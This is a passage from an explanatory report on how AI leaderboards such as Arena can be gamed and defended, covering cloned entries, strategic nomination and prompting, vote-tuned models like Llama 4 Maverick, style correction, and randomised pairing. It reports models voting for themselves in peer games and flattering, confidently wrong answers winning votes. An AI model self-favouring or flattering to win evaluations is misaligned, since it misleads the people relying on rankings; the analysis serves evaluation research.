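Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 first. If copy 1 scores 1490 and copy 2 scores 1510, the rule lowers copy 2 to 1490. If copy 1 scores 1510 and copy 2 scores 1490, nothing changes. In both cases the company's best score is copy 1's score, so entering copy 2 doesn't give it a second chance at a lucky score. The company has to rank the copies before it knows which one will be lucky. The rule works even if the platform doesn't know which models are clones.

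The guarantee is approximate. With enough models and enough votes per pair, a company can gain very little by doing anything other than entering each of its models once, whatever rankings the companies submit. This small gain comes from the new competitor effect. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning was about zero, though a few models rose by up to two places.

The rule can also make the ranking more accurate, because companies often know which of their models is better. If they rank their models correctly, the rule cannot increase the largest error in any model's score. In the simulations, the rule usually produced a more accurate overall ranking even when companies made some mistakes.

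The drawback is that a wrong ranking can keep a good model's score too low. Suppose a company ranks A above B, but visitors clearly prefer B, and the scores settle at 1480 for A and 1520 for B. The basic rule lowers B to 1480, and more votes will not correct this. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest applying the company's order only to models with overlapping confidence intervals. Clear evidence from votes then overrides the company's order, but the guarantee against clones is slightly weaker.

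Companies might also misreport on purpose. A company with a slightly better closed model and a weaker open one might rank the open model first, so that the open model cannot lose first place among open models because the closed one had bad luck. Correcting scores separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, provided the company enters each model only once. But two models could then appear in a different order on different leaderboards, which would confuse readers.

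A more serious problem is that the guarantee assumes companies submit all their models together, whereas on Arena they add models throughout the year. A company could enter a clone, look at its score, enter another ranked above it, and repeat until one scores well by chance. The rule does not stop private best-of-$N$ testing either, because the losing variants never enter the public ranking. To counter such testing, Hays and colleagues rely on fresh votes after release.

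### Adding copies of another model

A company can also raise its model's rank relative to a rival's by adding copies of a third model that its own model beats more often than the rival does. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. Like strategic voting, it exploits the link to the Borda count.

Suppose every pair of models has ten battles. B beats A six times, A beats C eight times, and B beats C seven times, so B leads A by 13 wins to 12. Each added copy of C gives A eight more wins and B only seven.

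| Copies of C added | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 13 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 28 | 27 |

With two copies, A overtakes B, even though visitors still prefer B to A. This could not happen if the votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, because B, as the stronger model, would beat C more often than A does. A company that enters clones of its own model benefits from luck, whereas strategic nomination works because the statistical model doesn't match people's tastes.

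Fleisig and colleagues tried this on their set of 100,000 votes. For each of the 55 models, they added ten copies of whichever other model raised its rank the most. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most were between one and seven.

These gains are probably too high. The simulated copies repeated the original model's recorded battles, including any lucky results, whereas real copies would get new votes. With only about 70 battles per pair on average, some of the apparent differences between opponents were due to chance. Picking the best of 54 candidates favours the lucky ones, just as picking the best of ten equal entries inflates the top score.

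Similar shifts can happen without any manipulation. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data, the remaining models moved by up to four places in the ranking. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced some of these changes, but not all.

You-Rank-We-Rank would not prevent strategic nomination, because a company that ranks its target model first keeps that model's score unchanged. Arena requires listed models to be first-party, which should block direct copies of another company's model, but a company could still train its own model with similar strengths and weaknesses.

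### Giving less weight to the bottom of the table

Fleisig and colleagues propose a different defence, borrowed from the voting system of Nauru, a Pacific state. Nauru's version of the Borda count gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on, so differences near the bottom hardly matter. Research on Nauru's elections has found that strategic nomination seems far less effective there than under Kiribati's ordinary Borda count.

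To apply this to battles, they first rank the models by their head-to-head results. A model in place $r$ then gets the weight

$$w = (1 - \beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

and wins by models with higher weights count for more in the Bradley–Terry calculation. With $\beta = 0$ the calculation is the ordinary one. At $\beta = 0.75$, which Fleisig and colleagues found to be the best compromise, the first model has a weight of 1, the tenth about 0.33 and the 55th about 0.26.

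This harmonic weighting cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weighting also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating.

Fleisig and colleagues also suggest preventing companies from submitting many similar models at once. That would work against clones too, but the platform would need to tell which models are similar. Hays and colleagues doubt that it could do this reliably, since it may have no access to the inner workings of proprietary models and a company could alter each copy just enough to pass as new.

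## Prompts and answer styles chosen to win votes

A model can rise in an arena's rankings even if its company enters it only once and every voter picks the answer they really prefer. Because visitors write the prompts, anyone who wants a model to win can ask about things it does well. Developers can also train a model to write in the way visitors like.

### Asking in Hungarian

Fleisig and colleagues tested what they call strategic prompting, the choice of prompts that favour a particular model, on the same 100,000 Arena votes they used for their voting attack. For each of the 55 models, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of recorded battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian, and Phi-3 Medium from 46th to 32nd with Scots. No model gained more than 15 places,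 but as few as 500 added battles could change a model's rank.

The attacker asks questions in Hungarian and votes for the better answer, which comes from the target model more often than it would in English, so they don't have to work out which model wrote which answer. Tests for dishonest voting wouldn't detect this because the votes are honest.

As with strategic nomination, some of these gains are probably luck, because the simulation repeated recorded battles and included languages with as few as 20 of them. A model that had an even chance of winning each battle and fought 20 in each of 40 languages would be expected to win about 74% in its luckiest language. In Fleisig and colleagues' regression, models with fewer battles in their best language tended to gain more, which fits this explanation. But luck can't explain all of the gains. When the researchers grouped prompts by traits such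 as creativity and mathematics instead of language, which should give larger groups, the biggest gain was still 14 places. An operator would also find it harder to notice extra creative prompts than extra prompts in Croatian.

Adding ten copies of a helpful third model and then the favourable prompts raised one model 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from the combination.

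The mix of prompts also changes when nobody is cheating. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian would have gained from this without improving.

### Giving every group of prompts the same weight

One defence is to sort the prompts into groups and give each group the same weight. If $w_g$ is a model's win rate in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number of battles in that group, $n$ is the total and $G$ is the number of groups, the two averages are

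$$\text{ordinary} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,w_g, \qquad \text{equal weights} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g w_g$$

Suppose models A and B have met in 10,000 battles. A won 45% of the 9,900 in English and 80% of the 100 in Hungarian, or 45.35% overall. If A's supporters add 1,550 Hungarian battles and A keeps winning 80% of them, its overall rate rises to 50%, level with B. If the leaderboard gives the two languages equal weight, the extra battles don't change A's average, but that average is 62.5% from the start, so A leads B comfortably without any manipulation.

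Whether equal weighting is an improvement depends on whether Hungarian should matter as much as English and whether the groups are drawn sensibly, since splitting one group into two doubles its influence. Equal weighting also makes small groups an easy target for fake votes, because a vote on a Hungarian prompt in this example counts 99 times as much as one on an English prompt. An operator could reduce both problems by fixing the weights in advance to match how people actually use the models, though it would have to defend its choice.

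Fleisig and colleagues also sketch a method without fixed groups. It gives each answer $x$ a score that draws on the strengths of the models behind all the recorded answers $z$, with similar answers counting for more:

$$\tilde{s}(x) = \sum_z K(x,z)\,e^{\xi_{m(z)}}$$

$K$ measures how similar two answers and their prompts are, and $m(z)$ is the model that wrote $z$. The chance that $x$ beats $y$ is $\tilde{s}(x)/(\tilde{s}(x)+\tilde{s}(y))$. Many similar prompts add terms to both sides' scores, so each further win should raise the target model's strength by less. The researchers have not tested either defence on real votes.

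According to LMArena, Arena has kept only a limited number of battles for each of the most common prompts since July 2025, which removes about 10% of votes. This limits the effect of sending the same question repeatedly, but doesn't prevent someone from sending many different questions in, say, Hungarian. A more ambitious approach is to drop the single ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to estimate a separate set of Bradley–Terry strengths for each prompt, so readers can look up the ranking for their own kind of question.

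### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena result that a different version had earned. That version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's own materials described it as an experimental chat version "optimized for conversationality", according to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026). Most leaderboard readers would not look there for the disclosure. Researchers who compared the two versions found that the Arena one wrote longer, more polished answers with more emojis.

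Arena criticised Meta, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, added the released version to the leaderboard and promised stricter rules. In a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", while the released version had no such tuning and was "further down". He took this as a reason to distrust the leaderboard, and noted that Claude Sonnet 3.7, which he called a great model, was not near the top either.

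Zuckerberg had an obvious motive to play down a ranking in which his company's public model did badly, but his remark is unusually direct evidence that a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts.

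The case is close to a natural experiment because both versions were Maverick models, so much of the gap between their ranks should reflect the effect of tuning for voters. That doesn't prove the tuned version was worse to use, since some people may like a chattier model. But a buyer who chose Maverick because of the tuned version's rank got the other version.

### Learning from past battles

A developer can tune a model for voters more easily if it knows what they ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others. On at least one day in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. Access to data also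 depends on hosting, because a developer that serves its own model receives every prompt sent to it, while one that relied on an outside host could request only 20% of the data from its model's battles.

Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models. That motive is reasonable, but companies already at the top still learn the most about how to keep their high rankings.

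Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat themselves. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues' models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates. The topics are also uneven. One released set of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of that data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

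| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena disputes the 112% gain, from 23.5% to 49.9%, because no person voted on the answers. The gain corresponds to about 200 Elo points. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a high correlation across ordinary models does not guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. They conclude that the gains are specific to Arena, since MMLU scores fell slightly. That goes a little too far, because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and would not measure a real improvement in writing or conversation. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like prompts without adding to exam knowledge.

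Singh and colleagues point out that developers can use the data without training on it directly, either to decide which other training data to emphasise or as a pattern for artificial examples.

### Correcting scores for length and formatting

In August 2024 the group that ran the leaderboard tried to separate what models say from how they present it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

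$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

Each $z_k$ is a difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that difference on votes. LMSYS used four features: length, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For answers of $L_A$ and $L_B$ tokens, the length feature is a rescaled version of

$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

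Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Fitting the statistical model to the votes gives the strengths and the style effects together. The corrected ranking uses only the strengths to estimate how the AI models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If the rescaling puts each feature in units of its standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gains 43 Elo points, enough to win 56% of the time against an otherwise equal model.

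The correction changed some models' ranks substantially. Three of these start in sixth place because models could share a rank at the time.

| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
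| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell the most, which fits the suspicion that presentation had been making up for weaker content. The leader stayed first, so style did not fully explain the rankings.

The correction can also remove too much. A long answer may win because it is padded or because it explains more. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The regression includes a term for each model's strength, so general differences in quality don't distort the estimated effect of length. But if a model writes more on the prompts where it has more to offer, the regression attributes some of that quality to length. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and planned randomised trials.

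The effect of style also varies with the task. In August 2025 LMArena found that it differed between web search and ordinary chat, and made the ranking without style correction the default on its search leaderboard. Other arenas also correct for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects for length and formatting, and also for how long an answer takes to load.

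### Cheerful answers and confident errors

A correction covers only features that someone has thought to measure. In April 2025, the month of the Maverick dispute, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to the correction. A Gemini model sorted each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With the new correction, the experimental Maverick and Grok 3 dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

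Those win rates overstate the effect of a cheerful tone because they aren't adjusted for model strength, and recent models tend to be both stronger and more expressive. In the regression, which does adjust for strength, the largest tone coefficient in magnitude was −0.043, for a negative tone, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero. The length of Maverick's answers probably won it more votes than its emojis did, though the emojis may have attracted the most attention.

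Tone is also only a rough measure of flattery, in which a model praises the user or agrees with a mistake. LMArena's example of a very positive answer contains some flattery. When asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk, the model calls this "a very specific and delightful question", names James Dean and adds touching details about the dog. The regression includes the answer's length, emojis and tone, but not whether James Dean owned such a dog.

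The most serious limit of style control is that it does not account for accuracy. If a correct answer and a confident false one have the same length, formatting and tone, every $z_k$ is zero and a vote for the false answer counts in full. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, gave judges deliberately flawed answers and found that they rated answers with factual errors more favourably than ones that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy and other qualities separately improved the judgments of language models, but brought no significant improvement with crowd workers.

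Staff at Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and so competes with vote-based leaderboards, disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. That is hard to reconcile with the results from the Berkeley students, who agreed with most of the visitors' votes after checking facts, although they judged much older models. Two people choosing at random between two answers would disagree only half the time, so the difference may come from the battles Surge chose or the standards it applied, as well as from the voters.

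Peer rankings have a similar problem. Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that language-model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. A ranker can't simply correct for this with Arena's coefficients, because those describe human preferences.

### Is style part of the answer?

LMSYS concedes that preference depends on how a model says something as well as on what it says. A clear layout saves the reader time, and a tactful answer to a worried patient is better than a blunt one with the same facts. In LMArena's results, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them and are disappointed when it stays polite. Removing the effect of style from such votes would remove part of what the user asked for.

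This is a good reason to publish an uncorrected ranking, but not to treat it as a measure of capability. Someone choosing a companion for casual conversation can reasonably use the uncorrected ranking, but bold text is useless to someone whose software will process the answers without a person reading them. A large gap between a model's corrected and uncorrected ranks is useful to both, since it shows how much of the model's success depends on presentation.

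The argument is also weaker for style that developers produce to win votes. Visitors to an arena read an answer once and pay nothing extra for a long one, so they may reward habits that would annoy them in daily use. Developers can even train these habits into a model by accident. Many train their models against a reward model, which is an automated stand-in for human preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* found that a strong bias towards particular formats can result when less than 1% of the preference data is skewed.

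### Why the tuning doesn't stop

If most developers tune for a leaderboard, one that abstains falls behind. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat this as a game. They study tests with fixed answers rather than votes, but arenas create similar incentives. Each developer has a model of a given capability and chooses how much effort $e$ to spend on tuning it for the test. Its payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of the effort:

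$$\text{payoff} = R_{\text{rank}} - c(e)$$

The question is whether the developers can reach a Nash equilibrium, a state in which none of them would gain by changing its own effort alone. Chen and colleagues prove that there is at most one, in which nobody tunes and the ranking is correct. The argument goes as follows:

1. In an equilibrium, a weaker model can't outrank a stronger one. The stronger model needs less extra effort to reach any given score, so its developer would find it worthwhile to retake the place.
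2. The weakest model is therefore last, and its developer saves money by not tuning.
3. The developer one place up then stays ahead without tuning, so it stops too, and the same reasoning continues to the top.
4. If nobody is tuning, a developer will start as soon as overtaking the next model costs less than the higher rank is worth.

The equilibrium therefore exists only if, for every rank $r$,

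$$c(\text{effort needed to overtake}) \geq R_{r-1} - R_r$$

Suppose first place is worth $5 million more than second, and the second-placed developer spends $1 million on tuning to take it. The developer of the better model then tunes until its rival can no longer profit from catching up, and the rival stops tuning. The leader no longer needs to spend on tuning, so it stops too, which gives the rival a reason to start again. Companies don't undo their tuning, but each new release reopens the contest. The condition is most likely to fail when models have similar scores, as they do at the top of Arena.

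Chen and colleagues' analysis ignores noise in the scores and assumes that developers know each other's capabilities. With noise, a developer can't be sure that a little tuning will be enough, which might ease the competition or lead to even more spending.

### Tuning every model before the test

Under the proposed remedy, tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every model on the same task-specific data before scoring it. Tuning has diminishing returns, so models that were already tuned for the task improve little, and the others catch up.

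Chen and colleagues illustrated this with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared tuning, 18 extra training steps of eight examples each were enough to change the ranking. After 500 shared steps, the 7-billion-parameter model needed another 5,890 steps to match the score of the 14-billion-parameter model. After 3,000 shared steps, they estimated from fitted curves that changing any rank would take at least 384,668 extra steps. Because that figure is an extrapolation and all the models belong to one family, it shows that the number of extra steps needed rises steeply but shouldn't be taken literally.

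The equivalent on an arena would be to train every model on the same past votes before its first battle, which would remove the advantage of having more Arena data. But the operator would need to be able to train companies' closed models, and the leaderboard would rank versions that nobody can use, which was Arena's objection to Maverick. The training would also teach every model to produce whatever voters reward, including confident errors.

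Style control is easier to apply, because it adjusts the votes afterwards without changing the models. It makes rank harder to gain by removing the benefit of the easiest tactics, at least until developers find a feature that the regression leaves out. An operator can also reduce the reward for moving up one place by giving models the same rank when their scores are too close to separate.

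## Random pairing, hidden names and shuffled order

Style control adjusts votes after visitors have cast them. Before the vote, an operator can pair models at random, hide which model wrote which answer, and shuffle the order in which the answers appear. These measures take little effort, but each blocks only one kind of manipulation.

### Waiting for the right battle

If voters could choose which models to compare, a model's supporters could repeatedly pit it against a close rival. Arena has a side-by-side mode in which visitors choose both models, but it leaves those votes out of the ranking. In ordinary battles, the site picks the models. According to Arena, it draws new ones after every vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat, so a visitor who has just seen the names can't use them to vote on that pair again.

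If all pairs are equally likely and there are $N$ models, then

$$P(\text{a given model appears}) = \frac{2}{N}, \qquad P(\text{a given pair appears}) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}$$

With 300 models paired at random, a given model appears in 2 of every 300 battles, so a manipulator waits about 150 battles for each chance to vote on it directly. Waiting for one particular pair takes about 44,850 battles. Raising a newly listed model by 10 points would take 30 fake wins, or about 4,500 battles.

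The real wait may be much shorter, because $N$ counts only models that still appear in battles. In spring 2025, Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models. With the remaining 38, the wait would be about 19 battles. Random pairing also can't stop an attacker from using the battles in between, since votes on other pairs can change the target model's ranking too.

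### Why arenas don't pair all models equally often

Uniform pairing wastes votes on lopsided matches. If one model beats another 90% of the time, one more vote reveals little about the gap between them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a vote is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the favourite's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for the lopsided one, so a vote on the even match provides nearly three times as much information.

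Chiang and colleagues therefore concentrated votes on models of similar strength, and later proposed a rule for choosing pairs:

$$P(\text{pair } a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n_a+1}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of battles the pair has had and $\sigma_a^2$ is the estimated variance of the results. The difference between the two terms is how much one more battle would shrink the pair's margin of error. If two pairs have equally variable results, a pair with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be chosen as a pair with 400.

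Pax Historia, a game site whose players compare AI-written game content without seeing the models' names, is another arena that selects pairs for the information they provide, according to its *Pax Arena Methodology*.

The choice of pairs matters most for narrow questions, such as whether a new version of a model beats the old one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) simulated this using a statistical model fitted to Arena votes from 2024. In the simulation, direct battles between two versions are more lopsided than their scores imply, as if the score gap were 1.37 times as large. After 3,000 votes against unrelated opponents, the estimated win rate of the new version over the old was off by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points after 3,000 direct battles. Across the whole leaderboard, however, taking into account which models are related when choosing pairs would reduce the number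 of votes needed by only about 2.5%.

Choosing pairs by their past results also gives a manipulator a little influence. As Min and colleagues note, the next pair on Arena depends on the votes already collected, so fake votes could affect later pairings as well as scores. If the score calculation gives extra weight to rarely shown pairs, an attacker with limited votes would have more effect by saving them for those pairs, because a fake vote on a pair shown a tenth as often counts ten times as much.

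### Unequal shares of the battles

Arena has also departed from uniform pairing for reasons other than precision. Singh and colleagues sampled about 150 battles a day and found that the peak daily share of battles was 34% for a Google or OpenAI model, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for a Reka model. With 38 models in uniform rotation, each would have appeared in about 5% of battles. Reka's figure rests on about five battles, but chance can't explain the gap between those five and the 51 behind the 34% share.

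Singh and colleagues asked Arena to return to the rule that Chiang and colleagues had proposed, which favours pairs with few votes or uncertain results, regardless of who made the models. Arena defended its practice as a service to visitors. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April 30 version of Arena's policy, lists increased sampling of new and leading models. Extra battles make statistical sense for new models, whose scores are the least certain, but for leading models they mainly make the site more pleasant to use, though they also help separate close contenders. The current policy on Arena's site omits both examples and mentions only "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

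Unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores by itself if the calculation corrects for it, but it does affect their precision. A model with ten times as many battles as another has a confidence interval about a third as wide.

A model that appears often is as hard to rig as one that appears rarely, provided each model's share of battles stays constant. An attacker would meet a model with a 34% share in about every third battle, but that model also collects honest votes faster, so the attacker needs more fake ones. These effects cancel out, so raising a model's score by 10 points takes the attacker about 3% as many battles as the whole site has run since the model joined, whatever its share.

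### Pairs that never meet

The reweighting method that Chiang and colleagues describe requires every pair of models to have some chance of appearing in a battle. A retired model has no chance, so reweighting cannot make up for its missing battles. Arena therefore goes too far when it claims in its policy that reweighting keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it sets.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% on the other. The first 1,000 battles mostly used the task that suited B, and the next 1,000 mostly used the one that suited D. If D retired halfway, it kept its poor early record, and the final order of all four models changed. The win rates were invented, so the simulation shows that retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it has distorted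 Arena's.

Retirement also affected some developers more than others. Arena had retired or almost stopped showing 80% of proprietary models, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, so a proprietary model was nearly twice as likely to remain in battles. At the time, only 47 models were officially listed as retired. Arena has since promised a public list of every model it removes from battles. Outsiders can use the list to check for this problem, but it doesn't correct the scores.

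### Drawing judges at random

In a peer ranking, the operator can also choose at random who judges whom. Academic conferences face a similar problem when two researchers agree to praise each other's papers, since they can arrange to review each other if reviewers can influence which papers they receive. Organisers can make this harder by assigning reviewers partly at random and limiting the chance that any given reviewer gets any given paper, but some papers then go to less suitable reviewers.

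The benefit is easy to calculate for a ranking of 12 models in which three judges score each answer. Suppose an ally adds one point to a model's scores. If the ally can get onto every panel that judges the model, the model's average rises by 1/3, or 0.33 points. If the operator draws each panel at random from the other 11 models, the ally is on it 3/11 of the time, and the average gain is

$$\frac{3}{11} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.09 \text{ points}$$

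The ally would add the same amount if all 11 models judged every answer. Random assignment prevents allies from choosing their panels, but it doesn't remove the advantage of having an ally. That advantage shrinks in a larger pool, falling to about 0.01 points with 100 models.

Small random panels also take less time. In PeerRank, where every model judged every answer, the round of judging that produced the ranking took 3.9 hours. Margalit and colleagues suggest sampled panels for larger groups, but don't say how many judges a stable ranking needs.

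Random selection is a weak defense against a company with many models. Agent Island draws seven players for each game. If all 49 models were equally likely to play, a model would meet one particular ally in only 12.5% of its games, but an OpenAI model would meet at least one of the company's 10 other models in 78% of its games.

### What names do to scores

Hiding names should stop judges from rewarding a model's reputation. PeerRank tested this by having its models judge again with the names visible. The answers came in random order both times, so the difference between the two rounds isolates the effect of the names. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The comparison leaves out the scores models gave themselves, so these changes come from how models responded to each other's names.

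Names can therefore distort a ranking even if nobody cheats. Hiding them also makes a pact harder to carry out, because a judge has to work out which answer belongs to its ally.

Peer Arena's games are a tougher test because the voters are also the candidates. Oddbit ran some games with names shown and others with names hidden, but its model profiles label their second set of figures only "Other". This almost certainly means games with hidden names. Limitless says the site's main figures are for named games, with a switch to the anonymous ones. Its example from the named games, GPT-5.1's 46 self-votes in 70 games, matches the main figures in Oddbit's profile of that model.

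| Model | Games (named / hidden) | Self-vote rate | Win rate | Rating without self-votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 70 / 33 | 66% → 94% | 51% → 70% | 1621 → 1398 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 / 29 | 82% → 86% | 45% → 34% | 1335 → 300 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 / 26 | 25% → 38% | 14% → 38% | 1435 → 1845 |

Hiding names did not stop models from voting for themselves. GPT-5.2's self-vote rate stayed above 80%, with a small rise that is well within chance. GPT-5.1's rise was too large to put down to chance, and with names hidden it cast only about two of its 33 votes for other models. This may be because other models' reputations could no longer influence its votes. In named games, its votes for others had gone most often to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two well-known models.

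Hiding names doesn't stop a model from voting for itself in these games, because it can identify its own speeches from the discussion it just took part in. An operator could instead relabel the speakers and give the transcript to a fresh copy of each model. The copy might still prefer the speaker whose views best matched its own, but it would have no direct information about which speaker was the same model.

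Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have gained most from hidden names. Extra self-votes explain part of its higher win rate, but its rating excluding self-votes also rose by 410 points. Perhaps other models had rated it lower when they could see that it was the smallest Claude model. The samples are small, and the opponents may have differed between the two modes. GPT-5.2's rating of 300 in Oddbit's profile may be especially unstable. It won about a third of its 29 games and cast around 25 votes for itself, so few votes in its favour remain once self-votes are excluded.

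### The advantage of coming first

PeerRank also measured the effect of always showing answers in the same order. With names hidden in both rounds, the model shown first scored 0.39 points higher in the fixed order than in a shuffled one. No model shown later dropped by more than 0.16 points. In Caura's July run, reported in *Opus 5 won. Fable 5 forfeited*, an extra 0.39 points would have moved GPT-5.6 from fourth place to second.

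The value of coming first may not be 0.39 in general, because each position always held the same model and the effect might depend on that model's style. For example, a long answer might benefit more from an early position than a short one. Rotating all 12 models through all 12 positions would separate the effect of position from the effect of style.

The effect of speaking order in Peer Arena might vary widely between models. GPT-5.2 won most often when it spoke first, while GPT-5.1 won 53% of its games when it spoke first and 80% when it spoke last. Claude Haiku 4.5 won 40% of its games when it spoke first and none when it spoke last, according to Oddbit's profile of the model. These differences may be mostly noise because there were so few games per position, but they don't support a general advantage for the first speaker.

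Shuffling gives every model an equal chance of having its answer shown first, though a judge may still favour the first answer. Over 420 questions, each of 12 models comes first about 35 times, give or take six. If coming first adds 0.39 points to an answer's score, that variation changes a model's average by only about 0.005 points.

The order of the answers can also bias battles between models. Suppose voters choose the first of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A model that always came first would gain about 35 Elo points, while random order would cancel the advantage. If the judge is a model, the operator can also show it each pair in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first answer gives each model one vote. This is harder with people, because they may remember their first choice.

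Shuffling the answers also helps keep the models anonymous. If the fourth answer always came from the same model, its allies could boost it by scoring the fourth answer highly, without seeing its name or recognising its style.

### When the text reveals the model

Even when names are hidden, an attacker's program can often recognise the target model by its writing style. Filtering out conversations that name a model deals with visitors who ask a model what it is, but it doesn't remove these stylistic clues.

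Hiding model names works well against the influence of reputation on human voters, but poorly against fraud. An ordinary visitor who admires a company will usually not know which answer came from its model, and has little reason to find out. An attacker with a program that identifies models from their answers hardly needs the names, so the operator has to rely on logins, rate limits and checks on voting patterns.

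Models that vote can favour an answer without identifying its author, for example when it contains a mistake they would make too. Margalit and colleagues also warn that an answer's style may weaken their blinding.

An operator could rewrite all the answers in one style before the judges see them. This would hide more of the stylistic clues to which model wrote each answer, but it could add or remove errors, and models would get no credit for writing clearly. A judge could also still favour its own answer for its content, so a peer ranking should exclude the scores that models give themselves, even when it hides the names.

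## Checking a vote-based ranking against held-out tasks

Random pairing and hidden names make a vote fairer, but voters can still prefer a model that gets things wrong. To find out whether a ranking tracks capability, an evaluator can give the same models tasks with known answers, compare the two rankings, and look closely at the models that voters favour most.

A second set of votes can't replace held-out tasks. The peer ranking by Yin and colleagues closely matches people's votes, which shows that models and people often prefer the same answers, but both may prefer answers that are confident but wrong.

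### A five-model example

Suppose five invented models have an Arena score and have also attempted 100 held-out tasks.

| Model | Arena score | Rank by votes | Tasks solved | Rank by tasks | Difference $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1510 | 1 | 58 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1500 | 2 | 71 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1485 | 3 | 64 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 1460 | 4 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 1430 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 0 |

The rank correlation in the Auto-Arena comparison was Spearman's. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, and its general form for $n$ models is

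$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here the squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho$ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Even a correlation this high would arise by chance 12% of the time, because 14 of the 120 possible orders of five models give a $\rho$ of 0.7 or more.

The correlation also doesn't show which model is out of place. A line fitted through the five pairs of scores predicts an Arena score of about 1481 for A, 29 points below its actual score. The other four models are within 10 points of the line. An evaluator would therefore read A's winning answers first, looking for padding, flattery or errors that voters missed.

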